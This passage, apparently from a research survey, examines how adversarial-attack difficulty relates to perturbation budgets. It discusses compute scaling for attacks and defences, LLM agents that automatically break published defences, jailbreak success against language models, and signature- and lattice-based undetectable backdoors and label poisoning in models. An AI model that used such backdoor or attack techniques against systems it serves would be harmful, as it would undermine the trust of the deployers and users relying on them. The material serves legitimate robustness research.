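Defenders also use computation, mostly for adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and then train it on the inputs that fooled it. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation both sides used on text classifiers. They built most of the classifiers from Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. One task was to recognise spam email. In the main experiments, the attacker could add ten tokens to the end of the text, which defines the allowed set without an ε.

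Howe and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of correctly classified inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of a model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The allowed set and the attacker's work were the same in both cases.

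Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a log-log plot, the points for each model size follow a line with a slope below 1, so the attacker's compute has to grow by a smaller factor than the defender's. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would raise the attacker's by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The lines for larger models lie closer to the side of the plot that favours the defender, and the researchers suggest that defending could eventually take less compute than attacking if this trend continues.

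The comparison is between growth rates, and the two axes measure different kinds of work. The defender does adversarial training once and then uses the model on any number of inputs. The attacker's axis shows the compute used on a single input, at a level where 98% of attempts fail. One success therefore takes up to 50 times that compute on average, and the attacker has to repeat the work for each further success. An attack reusable across many inputs would change this balance, but Howe and colleagues attacked each input separately, which they describe as making the attack very strong.

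They also let the attacker insert the tokens elsewhere in the text, which changed the allowed set. Large models kept most of their robustness when the tokens came nine-tenths of the way through the text, but no model reliably did so when they came at the beginning. Training that increases the attacker's work within one allowed set may barely increase it in another.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, registered a method and decision rule before examining any outcome, then reanalysed the released data. Across eight model sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute a defender needed to bring attack success down to 10% on the spam task grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N in this family, so the defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest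 model to 0.03% for the largest.

However, the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest through 5, and Canale thinks this probably lowered the exponent. The four smallest sizes, which shared a recipe, give an exponent of 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to be conclusive. Each size also had only two training runs.

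Canale's exponent measures the defender's work against an attacker who always runs 128 steps. The largest model is about 340 times the size of the smallest, so running 128 steps against it takes about 340 times as many FLOPs. The analysis doesn't establish how many steps would have pushed the success rate back above 10%.

### Expert time and automated attackers

Published attacks rarely come with a record of how long they took to develop. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *AutoAdvExBench*. To test whether language models could break published defences for image classifiers, they first tried to run the code from 211 papers. Most of it still didn't work after a few hours of manual effort, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For the rest, an attacker would have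 faced hours of work before testing an image.

Each language model then worked as an agent that could read files, write and run code, and decide what to do next. It received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered versions of the images within a fixed perturbation budget (8/255 under ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10). A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its original value. The agents had no limit on computation, but Carlini and colleagues urge anyone using the benchmark to report the resources an attack used.

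The best single agent in this first version broke 11 of the 51 defences. It couldn't get 20 others into a form that takes an image and returns a prediction. For another 9 it couldn't obtain gradients, and for 9 more a single gradient step didn't work. For the remaining 2, a single step worked but the PGD attack didn't. Most failures thus happened before the search that is measured in gradient steps and FLOPs. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. The age of those defences gave them some protection, which would disappear once someone rewrote the code.

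The benchmark also includes 24 defences that Google rewrote as teaching exercises in simple, readable code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of these but only 13% of the others. The two groups contain different defences, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap this large suggests that experts spend much of their time dealing with untidy code.

The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, and a run through the benchmark took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one GPU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the cheapest, at $0.51 per attempt. With a 13% success rate, it spent about $4 for each real defence it broke, assuming that its average cost also holds for real defences. This work is mostly fixed, since the agent writes one attack program and runs it on all 1,000 images. Developing an attack therefore costs a fraction of a cent per image, even after counting the failures.

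Success rates rose quickly between the two versions of the benchmark, both from 2025. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences on its own, and that a group of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. A defence that survived because nobody had spent a week attacking it may now fail, even if the classifier and ε stay the same.

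### Success rate is not work

A well-known comparison between machine learning and cryptography gives attack success rates, though it is easy to misread as a comparison of work. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* includes it on a slide headed "Attack Success Rates in Security", credited to the computer scientist David Evans. The slide lists 2^-128 for cryptography, 2^-32 for the security of computer systems and 2^-1 for machine learning. The thresholds at which each field would consider something broken are 2^-127, 2^-20 and 2^0, respectively. The slide appears again in Carlini's later talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*.

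All of these numbers are probabilities. A success rate of 2^-1 means that half of the attacks work, and 2^0 means that all of them do. The attack success rate against the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network is about 2^-2.2, because AutoAttack fooled it on 1,997 of the 9,368 images the network had classified correctly. The comparison fairly shows how much failure each field tolerates, but it doesn't show how long an attack takes.

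An attacker's probability of success is easy to confuse with the work the attack takes, because the two are closely linked for a cipher. An attacker who tries t different guesses at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability t/2^128. The same exponent therefore gives both the chance that one guess succeeds, 2^-128, and the number of guesses needed to be certain, 2^128.

A success rate of 2^-1 against a classifier doesn't mean that two attempts are enough. It is an average over images, and the same attack may succeed immediately on half of them and never on the rest. The link between work and success has to come from experiments. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate ρ rises smoothly with attack compute κ, and they describe the relationship by fitting

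log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b

where a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. While ρ is small, it grows roughly as κ^a. If a were 0.5, an attacker would need four times the compute to double a low success rate.

When *a* is positive, this curve approaches 100% as compute increases, which cannot be right for every classifier. For example, the certified network on RobustBench can lose at most 12.49 of its 44.73 percentage points of accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, so the success rate against it cannot exceed 28%, however much work the attacker does.

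## How distance came to stand in for difficulty

Research on evading classifiers began with spam filters, and its first formal definitions measured distance and work separately. Later papers on image classifiers often describe distance in words that suggest work, such as "hardness" and "strength".

### A spammer's cost and a spammer's queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who can send test messages to a filter and see which ones it flags. The spammer doesn't know how the filter works, but starts with one message that it flags and one that it lets through. The spammer also has an ideal message t, the one with the best sales pitch, and loses something with every departure from it. For a message x, Lowd and Meek write this loss as

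a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − tᵢ|

where xᵢ is the value of feature i, such as whether a certain word is present, and aᵢ is the price of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would probably cost more than removing most other words. If every price is 1 and every feature is a yes or a no, the cost is the number of features changed.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter c lets through:

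MAC(c, a) = min { a(x) : c(x) = 0 }

With this cost function, the cost of the cheapest unflagged message is a minimal adversarial distance with weighted features. Lowd and Meek then ask how many queries the spammer needs to find that message. They call a set of filters "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds a cheapest unflagged message with polynomially many queries. This number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. A weaker version, k-learnable, accepts any unflagged message that costs at most k times the minimum. Both definitions use cost to decide whether the spammer has succeeded and the number of queries to measure the spammer's work.

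Their example of a filter that isn't learnable lets through only two messages, x′ and x″. The spammer starts with x″ but would rather send x′. The filter flags almost every message the spammer tries, and each flagged message rules out only itself, so the spammer can find x′ only by a "lucky guess" or by making exponentially many queries. The filter itself is simple, since it can be written as a formula whose length is proportional to the number of features.

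Suppose there are 100 equally weighted yes-or-no features, and that x′ differs from the ideal message in 50 of them and x″ in all 100. A spammer who searches outwards from the ideal message has to test about 6 × 10^29 messages to reach x′. A different filter flags every message with fewer than 50 changes. Against this filter, the spammer can start from x″, undo one change at a time, and reach one of the closest unflagged messages after 50 queries. The minimum distance is 50 for both filters.

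Linear filters, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, are much easier to evade. When the features are continuous, the spammer can move from the flagged message towards the unflagged one, one feature at a time, until the classification changes. This takes at most one query per feature and identifies a feature with nonzero weight. The spammer then searches along each of the other features to find their relative weights, and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek prove that this method comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimal cost with polynomially many queries, where ε is a precision rather than a perturbation budget.

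With yes-or-no features, even working out whether a given feature matters is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The spammer doesn't need this information. They can start from an unflagged message and keep dropping a change, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still lets the message through. When all changes are weighted equally, the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes, again after polynomially many queries.

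Lowd and Meek recognise a link between the attacker's cost function and the number of queries the attacker needs, and they describe the general relationship as subtle. If the cost function gave every message the same value, the spammer would need no queries, because the unflagged starting message would already be optimal.

### A second type of cost

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Classifier Evasion*, call the number of queries "a second type of cost", in addition to the cost of the message. More queries take more resources and arouse more suspicion. Attackers can open extra webmail accounts or probe more slowly, but this also takes effort. The paper uses the number of queries required to measure how hard a family of classifiers is to evade, and advises defenders to choose a realistic cost function and query limit.

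A longer paper from the same group, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), studies classifiers for which either the flagged inputs or the unflagged inputs form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its members. The paper defines a "cost-ball" as the set of all inputs that cost at most C, which is the same thing as the ball of radius ε.

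Even with the same cost function, the number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on which of the two sets is convex. For ℓ1 costs and a fixed precision, *Classifier Evasion* reports that the queries needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of features D when the flagged set is convex. When the unflagged set is convex, the best method known at the time needed about D^5. With 100 features, these come to 100 and 10 billion queries, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Both figures are upper bounds, so a better algorithm could narrow the gap.

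### A work function for corrupting training

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) derives a lower bound on the attacker's "work function". The bound is for an attacker who corrupts a classifier's training, so it doesn't apply to someone who alters the inputs to an already trained classifier.

The target is a detector that treats every point inside a sphere of fixed radius as normal. It regularly moves the centre of the sphere to the average of the points it has accepted. The attacker keeps submitting points at the edge of the sphere, so that it drifts towards a point the detector currently flags. Work is the number of points submitted. If the detector starts with N genuine points, moving the centre by D radii takes at least

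N(e^D − 1)

points. With 1,000 genuine points, the attacker needs about 1,700 to move the sphere by one radius, 6,400 for two and 19,100 for three. Distance does predict work here, but only because Barreno and colleagues derived the relationship for this detector and this way of retraining it.

They also briefly consider evasion, writing that one can imagine a classifier with a few evading points that are computationally intractable to find, even for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier. They don't construct one, but the idea requires separating whether an evading input exists from how much work it takes to find.

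### Hardness as average distortion

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, define hardness in terms of distance. They attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, trying to make it mistake a digit of a source class s for one of a target class t. Distortion is the percentage of an image's 784 pixels that the attack changes. The hardness of a pair of classes is

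H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

where ε(s, t, τ) is the average distortion when the attack's success rate is τ. For example, suppose the success rate climbs steadily to 50% as the average distortion rises from 0 to 2%, and then to 100% as the distortion rises to 4%. The hardness is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 3% = 2%. Papernot and colleagues estimated it by running the attack with nine different limits on distortion, from 0.3% to 38.3%. The formula contains no steps, queries or time.

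For this attack, distortion was a reasonable stand-in for work. The attack changes two pixels per step and sets each to full brightness, so the number of changed pixels is twice the number of steps. Successful examples changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32, which takes about 16 steps. When Papernot and colleagues retrained the network with 18,000 additional adversarial examples, the average distortion rose by 37.5%, and they concluded that adversarial examples had become harder to craft. The number of steps would have risen by about the same proportion. With PGD, distortion is not proportional to the number of steps, because the attack can change every pixel at every step.

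Papernot and colleagues point out that more accurate ways of choosing which pixels to change reduce the distortion but take more computation. So even in their own setting, an attacker who uses one of these methods could lower the hardness score while doing more work.

The paper uses "strength" in another sense. It ranks attackers by what they know, from those with the training data and the network's full design down to those who have seen only examples of its inputs and outputs. An additional setting limits the number of queries for attackers who can query the network.

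### What "stronger" and "cost" refer to

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research, defines attack strength as the attacker's capability of "manipulating the input data" and gives a larger perturbation as an example of greater strength. Mądry and colleagues similarly write that the set of allowed perturbations "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". Both definitions are clear, but the words "strength" and "power" could just as easily refer to computing resources.

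Mądry and colleagues also ask how to train a network so that it has no adversarial examples, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily". They propose minimising the worst-case loss over the ball. If adversarial examples exist, this loss is the same whether an attacker needs ten steps or ten billion to find them. The formula therefore does not include how hard the examples are to find, although the paper's experiments with PGD address this.

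In a short passage on checking results, Carlini and colleagues use similar words for perturbation budget and attacker work. They call attacks with a larger budget, which allows more distortion, "strictly stronger", and iterative attacks, which take more work, "strictly more powerful" than single-step ones. Both comparisons are sound if the attacks function properly, but readers can easily take them to describe a single scale.

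Later papers continue this usage. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) lists the number of attack steps, the step size and "attack strength (ε)" as three separate settings, but it uses the word "strength" for the perturbation budget.

*TAME* (2026) presents a defence for models that relate images to text. When the defence takes one adaptation step per input, robust accuracy falls from 51.6% at a budget of 1/255 to 18.3% at 4/255, which the paper describes as "indicating stronger adversarial attacks". The experiment varies the budget and the number of steps the defence takes, so it doesn't show whether the attacks at 4/255 took more work. Scionis and colleagues use the less ambiguous term "perturbation strength", which describes the change to the input rather than the attacker.

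An attacker with a larger ε needs the same work or less to find an adversarial example, because every example available at 1/255 is still available at 4/255. None of these passages states the opposite, that a larger ε takes more effort.

"Cost" also has two meanings. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that compare images with other kinds of data, defines attack cost as the number of optimisation steps or queries a successful attack needs. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026), evasion cost is the cost of changing a website's features until the detector misses it. That paper treats attackers with limited queries separately. They search less efficiently, but their minimum evasion cost is the same.

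Changing an input can cost an attacker money. A phishing site that needs a valid security certificate, for example, may have to pay for one, and Lowd and Meek's spammer loses sales by sending a weaker message. The attacker bears these costs when using the evading input, however little work it took to find. Shifting a pixel by 8/255 instead of 4/255 adds no such cost.

### The case for assuming an unlimited attacker

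Researchers had good reason to distrust claims about how hard an attack is. *Wild Patterns* recounts how Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files in 2013. In their most aggressive attack, only 0.025% of the malicious files evaded a nonlinear version of the detector. They suggested that the classifier was robust because it used a transformation that is "mathematically hard to invert", which is a claim about the attacker's work. They and other researchers then showed that following the gradient was enough to evade nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov later used this method to show that such PDF detectors were vulnerable.

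Carlini and colleagues conclude from many failures of this kind that evaluators should assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who takes as long as necessary to develop the best possible attack. They note that spoiling the gradients may stop standard attacks without removing any adversarial examples. They also argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

The prices in the previous section support this last point. For the smaller of the two CIFAR-10 networks priced there, attacking one image costs about 0.002 cents for 100 steps and 0.02 cents for 1,000. A defence that withstands only the shorter attack therefore offers no practical protection. But this argument justifies ignoring only small limits on work. At the same rate, 10^20 steps would cost about $17 trillion. Whether a large limit matters depends on how much work the best attack needs.

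The argument also concerns white-box attacks. The guidance covers only white-box evaluation and mentions a limited number of queries as one possible form of black-box access. Carlini and colleagues report that black-box attacks often take orders of magnitude more queries, and that over 100,000 is not unusual. An attacker who can make 1,000 queries may well be unable to make 100,000.

Carlini and colleagues argue for measuring robustness to find out how a system behaves in the worst case and to compare machine learning with human abilities. Neither reason depends on a real attacker. Someone who wants to know whether any small change can make a classifier fail doesn't need to know how much work it takes to find that change.

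However, assuming unlimited work doesn't turn distance into a measure of effort. Suppose one classifier has a higher exact robust accuracy at 8/255 than another. Fewer of its images have adversarial examples within the budget, but those examples may take much less work to find than the other classifier's. Exact robust accuracy doesn't account for that work, so it can't be used to rank the two classifiers by how much work it takes to attack them.

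### Effort as a separate capability

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) bring work back into the description of the attacker by defining the attacker's capabilities in terms of knowledge, constraints such as perturbation budgets, and computational effort. They present effort as their own addition to the usual definition, meant to reflect the resources that attacks and defences need in practice. Effort also includes the complexity of the attack, which a count of gradient steps would miss.

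Schwinn and colleagues mainly study large language models, where the unlimited attacker is much harder to imitate in a test. An attacker with an unlimited perturbation budget can always defeat an image classifier by replacing the picture with a different one, so an attack that fails under those conditions must be faulty. Attacks on language models usually have no limit on how far the text may change, yet Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks typically succeeded on well under 100% of requests, even against undefended models. Text consists of discrete symbols, which makes gradients less useful, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length.

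People who wrote their own prompts did better than the automated attacks. Researchers who combined hand-written prompts with automated optimisation reached success rates near 100%. The attackers could already submit any text, so the improvement came from human effort and a better search method rather than a larger perturbation budget.

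## Why exact robust accuracy says nothing about work

Exact robust accuracy doesn't change when someone devises a better attack, because it depends on what the allowed set contains and not on how anyone searches that set. It therefore doesn't reflect the kind of improvement that hand-written prompts brought to attacks on language models.

### Existence and search

The argument that exact robust accuracy doesn't determine attacker work has two premises:

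1. Exact robust accuracy depends only on whether each test input has an adversarial example in its allowed set.
2. The existence of an adversarial example does not determine how much work it takes to find one.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of R(ε), which uses only one yes-or-no answer about the classifier per test input. Premise 2 needs examples, because on most familiar networks, adversarial examples that exist are also easy to find.

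Exact robust accuracy leaves the attacker's work undetermined only for inputs that have an adversarial example. Suppose it is 70% at some budget. Then 70% of inputs have no adversarial example within that budget, so no amount of work will find one, which is also what a certificate guarantees. Among the other 30%, one input may take no work because the classifier gets it wrong unaltered, another may take one gradient step, and a third may take more computation than any attacker could perform.

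The only general limit on the number of attempts an attacker needs is the size of the perturbation ball. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, this is at most 17^3072, or a little over 2^12,556. The limit is the same for every classifier, so it can't help compare them.

### The same accuracy at any amount of work

A toy classifier could store the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with their labels and give any new image the label of the nearest stored image in ℓ∞ distance. If test images with different labels are always more than 16/255 apart, this classifier correctly labels every point within 8/255 of a test image, so its exact robust accuracy at that radius is 100%.

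We now add one rule that uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file into a short string of random-looking bits. When the answer would be "cat", "deer" or "dog", the program hashes the pixel values, and if the hash begins with k zeros, it returns "truck" instead. The ten classes are equally common, so the rule can affect 30% of the test images.

Each of those images has adversarial examples for every practical k. The ball is smallest when every value of the original is at one end of the brightness range, which leaves each value nine possible settings instead of 17. Even that ball holds about 2^9,738 images. One hash in 2^k begins with k zeros, so even at k = 128 about 2^9,610 of those images are adversarial examples. Exact robust accuracy is therefore 70% for every practical k.

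Finding one of these examples takes about 2^k trials on average. The attacker can read the whole program, including the hash function and the value of k, but still has to hash an image to learn whether it triggers the rule. Gradients don't help, because changing one pixel by one step scrambles the entire hash. The table is based on an assumed 2^10 clock cycles per trial and Rosulek's 2018 cloud prices.

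| Leading zeros (k) | Average trials | Approximate cost of one adversarial example | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | Far below a cent | 70% |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | $3.50 | 70% |
| 55 | 3.6 × 10^16 | $130,000 | 70% |
| 75 | 3.8 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 70% |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^27 dollars | 70% |

At k = 10, an attacker needs less than a millisecond on one processor. At k = 128, no attacker could afford the search.

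Plotting the whole curve of accuracy against budget wouldn't distinguish these classifiers either. A budget of 1/255 allows at least 2^3,072 images, so every version has an exact robust accuracy of 70% at all budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The versions differ only at a budget of zero, where about three of the 10,000 unaltered test images happen to trigger the rule at k = 10 and almost certainly none do at k = 40.

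The example assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one, so each new image has a 1 in 2^k chance of triggering the rule and nobody can predict which images will. Cryptographers often make this assumption, but nobody has proved it for a hash function in use. If someone found a faster way to find images that trigger the rule, the attacker's work would fall, but exact robust accuracy would still be 70%.

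Lowd and Meek's filter that lets through only two messages is also hard to search, but their spammer can only send queries. The attacker here has full access to the classifier and still faces the same difficulty.

### The same work at any accuracy

With a linear classifier, the work stays the same while the accuracy changes. If the classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, the minimal ℓ∞ distance is

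|w·x + b| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

as long as the altered values stay within the valid range. The gradient of the sum is simply w, so one gradient gives the attacker both the direction of the nearest error and its distance.

For example, suppose all 3,072 weights equal 1, b = 0, and input values lie between −1 and 1. An input whose values are all 0.01 is 0.01 from the nearest error, and one whose values are all 0.05 is 0.05 away. At a budget of 0.03, exact robust accuracy is 0% if every test input is at distance 0.01, 100% if every one is at distance 0.05, and 70% if seven in ten are at 0.05 and the rest at 0.01. In each case, one gradient per input either produces an adversarial example or proves that the ball contains none.

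Choosing between two classifiers by exact robust accuracy can mean picking the one that is easier to attack. If a linear classifier has an exact robust accuracy of 90%, an attacker can make it fail on the remaining 10% of inputs with one gradient each. The hash classifier at k = 128 has an exact robust accuracy of only 70%, but its accuracy under any computationally feasible attack is still practically 100%.

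### Adversarial examples protected by signatures

The hash rule makes a perfect classifier worse to illustrate the gap between the adversarial examples that exist and those an attacker can find. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020) asked whether a defender could benefit from this gap.

Their notation uses separate symbols for the two quantities. AdvRisk_b is the highest probability of error that any attacker can cause by changing at most b bits of the input. AdvRisk_{b,s} is the highest probability for attackers who are also limited to circuits of size s, measured in elementary logic operations. Exact robust accuracy corresponds to one minus AdvRisk_b.

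The construction uses digital signatures, which the classifier can check with the signer's public key. Forging a signature is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but an attacker with unlimited time could forge a 300-bit signature by trying all 2^300 possibilities.

Garg and colleagues start with any classifier h that does well on unaltered inputs but has adversarial examples a few bits away from them. They sign every input x and attach the signature to it. The new classifier rejects the input if the signature is invalid and otherwise returns h's label. Rejecting an altered input doesn't count as a win for the attacker. Changing only the signature achieves nothing, because x and its correct label stay the same, so the attacker has to change x and forge a signature for the new version.

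In this simple version, the classifier needs a public key that isn't in the examples, and nobody can generate new examples without the secret key. Garg and colleagues therefore create a new pair of keys for every input and attach the public key along with the signature. An attacker could then substitute their own public key and sign the altered input with the matching secret key. Garg and colleagues prevent this by storing the public key in an error-correcting code, a longer encoding from which the classifier can recover the key even after many bits have changed. Replacing the key would take more changes than the budget allows.

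Suppose, with invented numbers, that h gets 5% of unaltered inputs wrong and that changing 20 bits can raise its error rate to 95%. Signatures have 300 bits, and the encoded key has 10,000 bits and can be decoded with up to 1,000 errors. An attacker with unlimited computation and a budget of 320 bits can change 20 bits of x and replace the signature with a forged one, so exact robust accuracy at that budget is at most 5%. An attacker who can't forge signatures can't raise the error rate noticeably above 5%, even with a budget of 1,000 bits. The classifier contains no secret, so this protection doesn't depend on hiding its code.

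Some classifiers, such as a car's traffic-sign classifier, can't reject inputs. For this case, Garg and colleagues build a two-label task in which each input contains an encoded message, an encoded public key and n copies of a short string. The string is a valid signature of the message if the label is 1, and an invalid random string if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 when at least one copy is valid.

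The attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which takes more changed bits than the budget allows. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes just one valid signature, but the attacker has to forge it. An unlimited attacker can do this for every input labelled 0, so exact robust accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Attackers who can't forge signatures almost never succeed.

Training a better classifier doesn't always remove the problem. Garg and colleagues apply the construction with rejection to a task that is hard to learn robustly. On the resulting task, attackers with unlimited computation almost always defeat any classifier that an efficient learning algorithm produces, though there is a classifier that withstands efficient attackers.

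Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, then some problems in NP are hard on average, provided that generating inputs and measuring distances are both quick. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Checking an adversarial example only requires measuring a distance and running the classifier, so for a given classifier and input, one can write a logical formula that has a solution exactly when an adversarial example exists, and the solution encodes the example. If there is a gap between the two types of attacker, some of these formulas have solutions that efficient algorithms can't find. The proof combines many of them into larger formulas that almost always have a solution, which efficient algorithms almost never find.

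This result limits premise 2. If every problem in NP had a polynomial-time algorithm, attackers could find an adversarial example in polynomial time whenever one exists. But a polynomial-time attack could take one gradient step or a trillion, and exact robust accuracy still wouldn't show which.

A defence can also rely on the difficulty of search without using cryptography. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, describe one called Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack on each incoming input and flags it if any input within ε gets a different label. The defence flags every adversarial example within ε of the original input, because the original has a different label. An attacker with a budget of ε or less therefore cannot succeed, however much work they do. With a larger budget, an unflagged adversarial example may exist, but if a standard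 conjecture holds, deciding whether one does is harder in the worst case than any problem in NP. The defender must solve an NP-hard problem for every input.

Other theoretical work limits the attacker's computation and drops the perturbation budget. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, model the attacker and defender as circuits of limited size. The attacker may submit any inputs, and the defender may flag suspicious ones. They prove that every classification task that a small enough circuit can learn has either a strong attack or a strong defence. Whichever exists has size about S and defeats every opponent much smaller than √S, and the attack does so with inputs that don't stand out from natural ones. If S is 10^12, for example, those opponents have well under a million operations. Exact robust accuracy instead limits the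 attacker's inputs and leaves its computation unlimited.

### Backdoors that need a key

Signatures can also create adversarial examples that only one person can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to get the loan approved.

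The simplest version of the backdoor uses a secret pattern of n bits and divides the input values into n groups. Each bit specifies whether the number of non-negative values in its group must be odd or even, and the backdoor opens when every group matches. Someone who knows the pattern can open it by flipping the sign of at most one value per group, and can choose the classifier's answer by setting one more value. An input chosen without knowing the pattern opens it with probability 2^-n.

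Suppose the original network has no adversarial examples. An attacker who can only query the classifier then needs on the order of 2^n queries, while one who can inspect the network can find the pattern directly with very little work. The classifier's exact robust accuracy is the same in both cases.

A classifier backdoored with a signature scheme treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer written in the message. Otherwise, it passes the input to the original network. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Even if the original has no adversarial examples, the backdoored version has one for every input, so its exact robust accuracy is 0%. The key holder can produce each one with a single signing operation.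 Everyone else would have to forge a signature, even with full access to the network and many of the key holder's examples.

The amount of work therefore depends on the attacker as well as the classifier. Two attackers can have the same perturbation budget and the same view of the network, yet one can find adversarial examples with almost no work because they know a secret the other doesn't.

In another of the paper's constructions, the company follows the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with all the weights and training data. The backdoor's key is a single list of numbers that the attacker adds to any input. An outsider who sees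 one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction and use it on every other input, which removes almost all of the fixed work.

Goldwasser and colleagues regard such backdoors as an obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training algorithm always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, and someone found an undetectable backdoor for it. No efficient test could then distinguish an honestly trained classifier, with an exact robust accuracy of 100%, from a backdoored one with 0%. A reliable verifier never certifies inputs to the backdoored classifier, so an efficient one that certified inputs to the honest classifier would be such a test. Therefore, no efficient and reliable verifier could certify the honest classifier.

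Planting a backdoor of this strength takes more than mislabelled training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels. If the model can learn from those examples which inputs trigger the backdoor, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the key was a single secret position, but both stayed at chance when the key was cryptographically hard. An attacker who sets the weights or the random numbers directly can get around this limit.

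### Ordinary networks

A reader could call these examples valid but contrived, since image classifiers don't normally contain hash functions or signature checks. Perhaps finding an adversarial example in an ordinary network always takes little work.

Worst-case complexity doesn't determine how much work it takes to attack a particular classifier. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which combine additions, multiplications by constants and the function max(x, 0). Their proof turns a logical formula into a network where finding an adversarial example means solving the formula. A fast method that worked on every ReLU network would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. But they choose the networks to suit the proof, "without considering how likely they are to arise in natural settings".

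In their experiments, however, inexact attacks together came close to finding the nearest adversarial example. They took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained nine small networks per data set, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven methods on every image, including PGD, the fast gradient sign method and plain random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example found. An exact solver then looked for the closest one that exists. The distance found by the seven methods averaged 2.04% to 4.65% above the true minimum, depending on the data set and the attack settings. On CIFAR-10, the difference was below 1/255 for more than 98% of the images.

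The faster attack settings took about 8 hours on one desktop computer, or 0.7 seconds for each pairing of an image with a network. The exact solver, slower attack settings and some test runs together used about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster, or more than one core-hour per pairing. On these networks, getting close to the best adversarial example took much less computation than finding the very best one.

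The comparison excludes images for which the solver didn't establish the minimum, and these could include the hardest cases. On average, 12% of images were excluded for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. The networks are also far from the state of the art. With standard training, they classified 48% to 56% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.68% for RobustBench's top-ranked network. Marro and Lombardi caution that the results may not carry over to other data or other defended models.

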